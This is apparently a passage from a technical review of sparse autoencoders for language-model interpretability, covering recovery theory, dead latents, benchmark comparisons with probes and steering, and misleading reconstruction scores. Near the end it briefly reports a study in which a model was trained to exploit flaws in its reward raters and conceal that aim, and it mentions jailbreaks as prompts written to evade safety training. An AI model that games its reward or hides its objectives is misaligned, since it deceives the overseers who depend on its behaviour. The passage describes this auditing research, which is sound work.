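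In the pentagon no two vectors lie on the same line, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active feature are therefore unique, since they need a spark above 2. Codes with two active features would need a spark above 4 to be guaranteed unique, and features 1 and 3 give an example of a collision. In a space with $d$ dimensions the spark is at most $d + 1$, so the guarantee for GPT-2 small covers at most 384 active features. The condition is stricter than necessary if values cannot be negative. For example, two opposite directions fail it even for $k = 1$, although the sign of the activation separates them.

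For a large dictionary, computing the spark is impractical, and a dictionary that barely satisfies the condition would be useless with any noise. A stronger requirement is the restricted isometry property, which says that

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \leq \lVert Wz \rVert^2 \leq (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries and some small $\delta$. The dictionary then roughly preserves the distances between sparse codes, and standard algorithms can find the right one. A dictionary of $N$ random directions has this property with high probability if the number of dimensions is at least some constant times $k \ln(N/k)$.

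Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million features with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery would need about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096. Both figures are rough because they are calculated with the unknown constants set to 1. In their simulations, recovery began to work when the constant was about 2, which raises the nonlinear figure to about 1,840. That is still below 4,096, although a real model's feature directions are not random.

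Recovering the dictionary is harder. Theorems guarantee that it is unique if the data are sparse enough and contain enough different combinations of features. The second condition matters because two features that always appear together in the same proportion cannot be distinguished from a single feature in the direction of their sum. Even then, the theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent will find the dictionary.

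### The limits of a one-pass encoder

Classical sparse coding has no encoder. For each activation, a solver searches for the code that minimizes

$$\lVert x - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

usually by starting from zero and making hundreds of small corrections. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortized inference, because training an encoder once saves the work of solving each case separately. The difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones is the amortization gap.

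A rough calculation shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 100 of them are active with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each latent takes the dot product with its own feature's direction. The other active features then add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09. With a million latents, the threshold has to be about 0.41 to keep false alarms to about three, and the encoder then misses about 41 of the 100 active features. A trained encoder could choose better directions. A solver has the further advantage of being able to subtract the strong features once it has found them, which leaves less noise around the weak ones.

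O'Neill and colleagues prove that some gap is unavoidable, and the pentagon shows why. When features 1 and 2 are both active, a solver with a small penalty returns almost exactly 1 for each, but the readout above gives 1.45. Suppose a better encoder reads latent 1 with weights $e$ and bias $b$. It has to return 1 when feature 1 is active alone and also when feature 2 joins it:

$$e \cdot w_1 + b = 1, \qquad e \cdot w_1 + e \cdot w_2 + b = 1.$$

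So $e \cdot w_2 = 0$, and by the same argument $e \cdot w_5 = 0$. But in a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both $w_2$ and $w_5$, and if $e = 0$, the latent has the same value for every input. TopK and JumpReLU have the same problem, since they leave the values of active latents unchanged.

The general proof is similar. If any two features can be active together, each latent's reading direction must be orthogonal to every feature except its own. This is possible only if the features are linearly independent, and a space cannot have more linearly independent directions than dimensions.

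The theorem shows only that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every possible sparse code exactly, including the values. Earlier theorems, which O'Neill and colleagues discuss, show that such an encoder can identify the right features with high probability on typical data if it starts close to the true dictionary. Both results can hold, as with the pentagon's neighbours, where the encoder identifies the right features and gets only their values wrong. The proof also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

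The size of the gap is therefore an empirical question. O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and measured the average correlation between true and recovered feature values. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and optimizing each code individually, starting from the SAE's output, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others. On GPT-2's activations, the encoder with a hidden layer produced the features that were easiest to describe. Sparse coding's features were no easier to describe than the SAE's, perhaps because the team had not tuned it well.

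Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is a bigger problem than the encoder. They trained SAEs on synthetic data with some combinations of features left out, then tested them on those combinations. The SAEs learned dictionary directions that were substantially wrong, and replacing the encoder with a solver while keeping the learned dictionary barely improved recovery. The same solver with the true dictionary did very well with up to 10,000 features, and a classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate on the unseen combinations.

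More data did not solve this for the SAEs. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, 1,000 examples raised the correlation for classical dictionary learning from about 0.5 to 0.98. The SAEs' correlation stayed lower at every sample size tested. The classical method also failed at larger scales, and its correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features.

A poor encoder could still be one cause of a poor dictionary, because an SAE trains its encoder and decoder together and the decoder adapts to the codes the encoder supplies. The encoder cannot be the only cause, because classical dictionary learning solves for each code without an encoder and still fails when there are thousands of features.

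### The first recovery test

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had worked together at the company Conjecture, published the first test of SAEs as a remedy for superposition in 2022, a few months after the toy models appeared. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and generated activations with about 5 features active on average. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and compared its dictionary with the true directions $f_1, \dots, f_{512}$, using the mean max cosine similarity,

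$$\frac{1}{512}\sum_{i=1}^{512} \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j).$$

The recovery score is the average similarity between each true direction and the learned direction closest to it. The autoencoder recovered the directions almost perfectly with sparsity penalties that varied by nearly a factor of ten and dictionaries one to eight times the true size, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. With too small a penalty, it reproduced the activations well but learned the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee recovery.

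The test was easy. A rule of thumb from simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggests that 5 active features out of 512 need about 46 dimensions, and this test had 256. The score also ignores any learned direction that is not the best match for a true one, so a dictionary could contain thousands of meaningless extra latents and still score 1. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found far worse recovery on a different synthetic test.

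Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also tried the method on a language model with 31 million parameters. They didn't know the true directions for this model, so they checked whether dictionaries of different sizes agreed with each other. They reasoned that dictionaries that had found the true directions would match, whereas incorrect ones could differ in many ways. Dictionaries of suitable sizes agreed closely on the synthetic data, but their average similarity on the language model never rose above about 0.4. The researchers later suspected that they had trained the autoencoders too briefly.

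## Sparse autoencoders on language models, compared with linear baselines

Sharkey also worked on the next attempt, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023). The team trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They measured how well a short description could predict each latent's activity, and scored principal components the same way.

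### Interpretability scores on Pythia

The scoring method came from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads five text fragments on which a latent is highly active and describes the latent. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the latent's value on every token of ten other fragments, five on which the latent is highly active and five random. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual values.

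In the early layers, SAE latents scored far higher on average than principal components, random directions or single coordinates of the residual stream. But they were "highly interpretable" only relative to these baselines. The first five latents in one layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31. A description with a correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in a latent's activity.

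The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, the latents scored about the same as independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding directions along which the activations' distribution is as far from Gaussian as possible. In the final layer, they scored barely better than any of the baselines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in late layers may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the scoring method doesn't take into account.

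Dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation space has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, although they reconstructed activations less accurately. A small dictionary has no more directions than PCA, so its advantage over PCA must come from something other than the number of directions, such as the sparsity penalty or the freedom to use non-orthogonal directions. The interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence for superposition.

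Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the model used these directions. They had Pythia-410M complete sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. Using activation patching, they replaced the values of selected latents with those from a version that had another name in place of "Bob", then measured how close the output came to that of the changed sentence. To reach a given closeness, they needed to patch fewer latents than principal components, and the total change to the activations was smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. But the sparser dictionaries could not bring the output as close to the target, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

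Cunningham and colleagues found that replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their sparse autoencoder's reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of 0.47 nats. Varying the sparsity penalty traded accuracy for sparsity smoothly, with no sudden improvement in fit at any setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

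### From one layer to GPT-4

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer. It decomposed the activity of the model's 512 MLP neurons into more than 4,000 latents, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. A one-layer model is a convenient test case because the MLP's output goes almost directly to the next-token scores, so a latent's effect on the output is easy to calculate.

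Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had tried the method on their large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent was active on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and on mentions of it in several languages. Amplifying that latent made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

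Both teams acknowledged that their autoencoders missed a lot. The Claude dictionaries used fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with its autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to roughly that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### Dead latents

About 65% of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Cunningham and colleagues had the same problem with MLP activations. In some of their dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active often enough to score, so there were fewer usable latents than neurons.

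Latents die because training adjusts them by gradient. If the linear part of a ReLU latent is negative on every token, the latent is always zero and small changes to its weights make no difference, so it receives no gradient from the reconstruction error. The flat part of $\tanh$ hid direction D from the gradient in the same way. In a TopK autoencoder, the same happens to a latent that is never among the $k$ largest. Common remedies are to restart dead latents during training or to add a loss term that trains them to explain part of the remaining error.

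Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, connect the problem to the shape of the activations. They measure how many dimensions a set of activations occupies by its effective rank,

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is proportional to the standard deviation along principal component $k$. Two directions with equal standard deviations have an effective rank of 2. If one standard deviation is three times the other, the effective rank is 1.75, although the larger direction has 90% of the variance.

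The vectors that attention modules add to the residual stream had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This pattern held across layers, datasets and models (GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3).

The 90% figure may be compatible with the earlier finding that a single direction holds most of the residual stream's variance. Wang and colleagues excluded tokens with extreme norms, and effective rank is fairly insensitive to one dominant direction. If PC1 held 97% of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional space and the other directions shared the rest equally, the effective rank would still be 67% of the full dimension.

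PCA is much more useful for attention outputs than for the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the principal directions were enough to recover 99% of the loss caused by zeroing the attention output. The residual stream needed 97% of its directions, which is consistent with the damage Salfati found when truncating it in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank of attention outputs mainly to the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs, which compresses them into a smaller subspace.

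Dead latents were most common where the effective rank was lowest. An SAE usually starts with random directions, and part of each random direction then points where the attention output hardly varies. Latents that happen to lie closer to the occupied subspace probably respond more strongly and win the competition to be active. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues take the top principal directions $V$ of the attention output and project the initial dictionary onto them:

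$$W_d \leftarrow VV^{\top} W_d, \qquad W_e = W_d^{\top}.$$

Training then proceeds as usual, and the latents are free to leave the subspace.

With a million latents on Llama-3.1-8B, this initialization and the SparseAdam optimizer together reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. SparseAdam does not update a latent's weights when their gradient is zero, whereas ordinary Adam keeps moving them using momentum from earlier steps. Initialization alone still left many dead latents at this size, more than the usual extra loss term did. Its reconstructions were better, though, so the latents that the loss term revived contributed little.

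Wang and colleagues leave open whether low rank causes latents to die. The improvement is also marginal for activations that fill most of their space. But for attention outputs, PCA helps an SAE by finding the subspace in which to search for directions, even though PCA's own axes may not be interpretable.

### The AxBench comparison

Interpretability scores do not show whether an SAE is more useful than a simpler method. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) directly compared SAEs with simpler methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model so that the concept appears in its answers. It used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with SAEs from Google DeepMind's public collection Gemma Scope.

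The 500 concepts for each layer came from existing descriptions of SAE latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept. The training set for a concept had 144 examples, half with the concept and half without, and cost less than a cent to generate. The evaluation set also included hard negatives, such as texts that used a related word in another sense.

The researchers scored detection by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. For steering, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model answered an instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 multiples and the other half to score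 it.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

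Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept, trained jointly for detection and steering. Difference of means, linear probes and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied for first in detection. SAE latents chosen by description were far behind, only slightly better than PCA. The ranking hardly changed when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, a setting that should suit a sparse method.

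Each concept was taken from the description of one of the SAE's own latents. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to find the best latent in the dictionary, the average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore usually contained a good detector for the concept, but it was often not the latent with that description. They acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to be about individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns. However, choosing a latent with labelled examples gives up the main advantage of an unsupervised method, and the result was still slightly worse than the difference-in-means baseline.

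The detection task was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, presumably because a text written to contain a concept tends to contain certain words. This makes the SAE's low score more striking, but the near-ties among the top methods are weak evidence about which would best detect a concept that has no typical vocabulary.

Two gradient methods did even worse than PCA. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations and scored each token by its contribution to the classifier's output. Integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.426, and multiplying the input by the gradient had 0.246. Reversing the sign of every score would turn 0.246 into 0.754, so the input-times-gradient scores contained information about the concept, but they usually ranked examples with the concept below those without it.

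Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. The direction that best detects a concept need not be the one that represents it, so adding the detecting direction to an activation may not produce the concept. Difference of means steered better than linear probes, but much less effectively than prompting.

Prompting is a fair baseline for controlling a model, but it doesn't explain the model's activations. The comparison among single directions is more relevant to explaining activations. Difference of means beat the SAE on average in that comparison, although it won on only 59% of the concepts. The SAE beat PCA on both tasks, even though PCA had the advantage of being fitted to texts that contained the concept.

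### Choosing latents by their effect

Several later studies argue that AxBench used the wrong latents for steering. People usually describe a latent by the texts that activate it. Like PCA, this ignores what the later layers do with the direction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that follow the input from latents that influence the output.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no obvious effect, but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The direction of another latent, in layer 22, pointed towards the unembedding vectors of words like "hair". Amplifying it made the model continue "She saw a" with a description of a girl whose hair was a mess.

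To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens whose scores a latent's direction would raise most. They then amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the model assigns a high probability to one of those tokens. This takes about six seconds per latent, or roughly a day of GPU time for a dictionary of 16,000. Latents with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the network. In the first half, most latents followed the input instead, and few latents in any layer both followed the input and had high output scores.

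They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The other methods' results in this table come from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
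| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

SAE steering improved about threefold over the AxBench figures, overtaking difference of means at both layers and ReFT-r1 at layer 31. But the unselected latents also scored much higher in the repeat than in AxBench, which Arad and colleagues attribute to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. At layer 31, this increase accounts for three quarters of the total gain, and selection raised the score by only about a fifth. The other methods might also have scored higher under the new conditions.

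Selection also removes concepts from the SAE's average when their latents fail the test, whereas difference of means and ReFT-r1 were scored on steering towards all 500. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts, or count each dropped concept as a failure for the SAE.

Other work supports the general idea that selecting latents helps. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its tokens, which raised the average steering score on Qwen-2.5-3B from 0.171 to 0.399. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. One reason may be that a dictionary splits a concept over several latents, and adding some of the concept's other latents seems to help.

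The benefit of Arad's filter is less certain. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested it on 500 AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same generated texts for every filter. The paper's own method has a language model judge each latent from both its inputs and its effects. Averaged over different numbers of retained concepts, this method scored 30.5% higher than Arad's filter and 23.2% higher than no filter, which puts Arad's filter about 6% below no filter. The unfiltered score was 0.140, so a 23% improvement would raise the SAE's score only to about 0.17, while prompting scored 0.731 at the same layer in AxBench.

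Some latents also steer the model only at impractically high strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discarded latents with almost no effect on the output, then searched for the strength at which each remaining one would steer a model with 9 billion parameters. At layer 20, only 2.7% failed to steer the model at any tested strength, compared with 46% at layer 36. A latent close to the output can therefore have a clear meaning and still be hard to use for steering.

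Prompting and LoReFT still rank highest after the 2026 studies, well ahead of SAE steering. Among single-direction methods, well-chosen SAE latents may now match or beat difference of means, but the evidence here comes only from Gemma-2-9B, on a reduced set of concepts.

### Probes for concepts known in advance

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025, found that SAE-based classifiers were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes on the activations were almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data well. One using about 20 latents could, but it was clearly worse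 than the linear probe on new kinds of prompts.

The dense probe generalized better than the SAE latents. This failure is more telling than a low score on the training distribution, because a common hope was that a few meaningful latents would generalize better than a dense probe, which can exploit any accidental pattern in 4,000 or so coordinates. The team lowered the priority of SAE research but did not rule out other uses.

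In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea more broadly, on 113 classification datasets. They made the tasks harder by reducing the number of examples, making one class rare, corrupting some labels, or testing on a different kind of text. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe built on them should have an advantage when labels are scarce or unreliable, because it has fewer plausible patterns to choose from.

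SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but with so many datasets, any reasonable method will do best on a few. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built systems that could choose between several ordinary classifiers, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved overall results. It gave no consistent improvement, so someone who already has labels for a concept has little reason to train an SAE to detect it.

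### Concepts nobody has labelled

A probe cannot find a concept that nobody has thought to label. SAEs were originally intended to find such concepts, but the tests above mostly leave this task out. Wu and colleagues point out that supervised methods need the concepts in advance, and that the two approaches can complement each other. Their benchmark is a small example of this, because every concept on which difference of means beat the SAE came from the description of an SAE latent.

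Cunningham and colleagues, for example, found one latent for apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "we'll" and another for those in words like "don't" and "won't". A third was active on apostrophes that often precede an "s", and removing it mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token. A researcher looking for punctuation would probably have trained one probe for all apostrophes and missed these distinctions. However, these are minor discoveries, and the researchers picked them by hand as good examples.

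Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend this use of SAEs in a position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The clearest evidence comes from their related study, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), which looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as which headlines attract more clicks. The method trains an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors a language model produces to summarize whole passages. It then selects the latents that best predict the outcome and has a language model describe them.

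On real datasets, the SAE-based method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as methods that asked a language model to propose them directly, and it used far less compute. On synthetic data with known answers, it also recovered more of the correct hypotheses. A hypothesis can be useful even if the SAE has not found the model's own features, because the latent only has to suggest a pattern that researchers can check against the texts. The result therefore supports SAEs as a tool for exploring data more than as an account of how a model works.

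Even for discovery, simpler methods can be competitive with SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find spurious patterns and mislabelled examples in their datasets, but then got similar results without an SAE. Reading the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest can be enough to reveal a problem in a dataset.

Finding something unexpected inside a model is harder. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that rate its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. SAEs helped, but because the successful teams could also search the training data, the exercise does not show whether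 they needed SAEs to find the objective.

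## High reconstruction scores that hid wrong features

The mixed results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against simple baselines leave open whether their dictionaries contain the features a model uses, and two 2026 studies found that a high reconstruction score doesn't show that they do. Such a score seems like good evidence because an SAE with only a few dozen active latents per token should reconstruct poorly if its directions are wrong. But one study found SAEs with near-perfect scores that missed a third of the variance outside a single direction. The other used synthetic data with known features, and its SAEs explained 71% of the variance after learning fewer than a tenth of the features.

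### Scores dominated by one direction

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, using middle-layer activations from five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each dictionary had four latents per dimension, with TopK limiting each token to 64 active latents. In most of these layers, massive activations put nearly all the variance along the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan call the remaining variance "content variance".

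Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance, $u_1$ the fraction of PC1's variance that the SAE misses, and $u_c$ the fraction of the content variance that it misses. The earlier formula for unexplained variance then has two terms:

$$1 - \text{reconstruction score} = w\,u_1 + (1 - w)\,u_c.$$

The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of their total error along it. Dropping the first term gives

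$$u_c \approx \frac{1 - \text{reconstruction score}}{1 - w}.$$

The score therefore understates the content error by a factor of about $1/(1-w)$, where $w$ is PC1's share of the variance. This factor is 10 when PC1 holds 90% of the variance and 100 when it holds 99%. Delisle and Tan found the approximation accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models they checked.

| Model | PC1 share | Reconstruction score | Content variance missed | Understatement |
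|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 5.5-fold |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32-fold |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31-fold |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 890-fold |

Of the nine models, Qwen's SAEs have the highest reconstruction score and Gemma-2-9B's have the lowest. But Qwen's SAEs miss the most content variance, and their splice cost is higher than Gemma's (0.115 against 0.080).

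Many published dictionaries largely avoid this problem. The median understatement was 1.02- to 1.05-fold in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, compared with 2.1-fold in the newer Gemma Scope 2. Preprocessing explains part of the difference. OpenAI normalizes each activation before encoding it, and for one of its dictionaries the understatement is 1.03-fold on normalized activations but 10.9-fold on the original ones.

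The score depends on how the text is split, because PC1's share does. A published Pythia-160M dictionary scored 88% on 2,049-token pieces and 97.6% on 128-token pieces, even though it missed slightly more of the content variance on the short pieces (19.4% versus 17.8%).

### How latents tile the first component

A single latent pointing along PC1 could reproduce a massive activation. TopK SAEs mostly use dozens of latents that are each partly aligned with PC1, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Suppose PC1 is the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and the activation is $(10, 0, 0)$. Each of these dictionaries reproduces it exactly:

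| Dictionary | Directions | Latent values | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned latent | $(1, 0, 0)$ | 10 | 10 |
| Tiles in one plane | $(0.2, 0.98, 0)$ and $(0.2, -0.98, 0)$ | 25 and 25 | 50 |
| Tiles in another plane | $(0.2, 0, 0.98)$ and $(0.2, 0, -0.98)$ | 25 and 25 | 50 |

The tiles work because their components perpendicular to PC1 cancel. These components can point in any direction perpendicular to PC1, so infinitely many such dictionaries exist, and tiles from different ones can be almost orthogonal. For example, the cosine between $(0.2, 0.98, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0, 0.98)$ is 0.04.

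TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large they are, so if two latents can be active, all three dictionaries are equally good. An L1 penalty is five times higher for the tiles. The length of a sum of unit vectors with positive weights is at most the sum of the weights, and the two are equal only if all the vectors point the same way. For an activation along PC1, the L1 penalty is therefore lowest when every active latent points along PC1.

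The ten dictionaries had between 38 and 106 tiles each, about 1% of the latents in use. Delisle and Tan looked for each latent in SAEs trained from other random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. They counted a latent as shared if the other dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. At most 2.6% of the tiles in any model were shared. Half of the dictionaries also had one or two latents pointing mostly along PC1, and these recurred in every run.

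On GPT-2's massive tokens, whose main property is a single large number, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1. Reducing the number of active latents to 32 lowered the tile count from 65 to 35, whereas doubling the dictionary's size barely changed the tile count.

### Why the most important latents do not recur

Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much zeroing each one raised the loss. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 expected for a random 50. Results were similar in Qwen and the three larger Pythia models.

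Removing the first of the two tiles in the first plane changes the reconstruction from $(10, 0, 0)$ to $(5, -24.5, 0)$, a squared error of about 625. Removing both tiles gives a squared error of only 100. A single tile looks important mainly because removing it leaves its partner's sideways part uncancelled.

To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still caused 88–100% of the original damage in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models. Researchers who use such a ranking to choose latents could therefore end up studying artifacts of training.

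The reversal affected only the top of the ranking. Across all latents, more important ones were slightly more likely to recur. The two Gemma models, where PC1 has a smaller share, had no reversal even at the top, and 87% and 92% of their top 50 latents recurred.

The result also depends on how one removes a latent. When Delisle and Tan replaced each active value with another active value of the same latent instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. Tiles may have similar values on all massive tokens, in which case swapping those values would barely disturb the cancellation. In Pythia-1.4B, however, only 27.5% recurred, so zeroing doesn't fully explain the result.

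Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and content error changed by less than 1%. This supports the explanation, but the penalty did not replace the tiles with one aligned latent. The number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The share of these partly aligned latents that recurred rose from 3% to 72%.

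In the older design, a ReLU with an L1 penalty, 95–100% of the top 50 latents recurred in all eight models compared. Developers had moved away from it partly because the L1 penalty shrinks latent values. The newer designs give more accurate values but are somewhat less stable.

Starting training with one latent along PC1 also helped in GPT-2, reducing the typical number of tiles from 65 to 1 and raising top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%. However, content error rose from 14.9% to 16.5%. Tiles may therefore capture something useful outside PC1, although this dictionary also had fewer latents in use, which could explain the higher error.

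### Training without the first component

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove PC1 before training and add it back afterwards. With $P$ as the projection onto PC1, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \mathrm{SAE}\big((I - P)(x - \bar{x})\big) + P(x - \bar{x}).$$

The language model still receives the large value it depends on, but the SAE no longer has to reproduce it. The table gives results before and after this change.

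| Model | Top 50 shared | All latents shared | Content variance missed | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 73.0% | 46.6% → 44.3% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% → 92.0% | 62.9% → 58.7% | 22.7% → 22.3% | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% → 94.5% | 66.2% → 68.0% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% → 99.5% | 47.8% → 61.4% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 0.115 → 0.065 |
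| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% → 94.5% | 58.1% → 60.6% | 21.7% → 21.5% | 0.080 → 0.078 |

The change made the top of the ranking far more reproducible, but it greatly improved accuracy only in Qwen. Part of the accuracy gain came from storing PC1's value as an extra number. When Delisle and Tan cut the budget to 63 latents to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its reduction in content error, and the three other models they tested kept 68–80%.

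Across all latents, sharing stayed between 44% and 68%, so PC1 does not explain most of the instability. At layer 3 of Pythia-1.4B, sharing was 30%, and it fell to 23% with PC1 removed.

The effect on other tests was mixed. The top 100 latents became easier to describe in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but harder in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy at classifying texts with 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model.

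Delisle and Tan also tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 latents. With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With PC1 removed, it worked in 7%, 38% and 2% of cases. Excluding latents aligned with PC1 from the original SAE's ranking worked about as well, at 9%, 32% and 4%, and required no retraining.

### SAEs against PCA with 64 coefficients

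PC1 also distorts comparisons between SAEs and PCA, because either method can score well by reproducing it. Delisle and Tan therefore compared the two methods on content variance. They gave PCA 64 components in addition to PC1, first the same 64 for every token and then the 64 with the largest values on each token. The second version is more like an SAE because it can use different directions for different tokens.

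| Content variance missed | 64 fixed components | 64 chosen per token | SAE | SAE with PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
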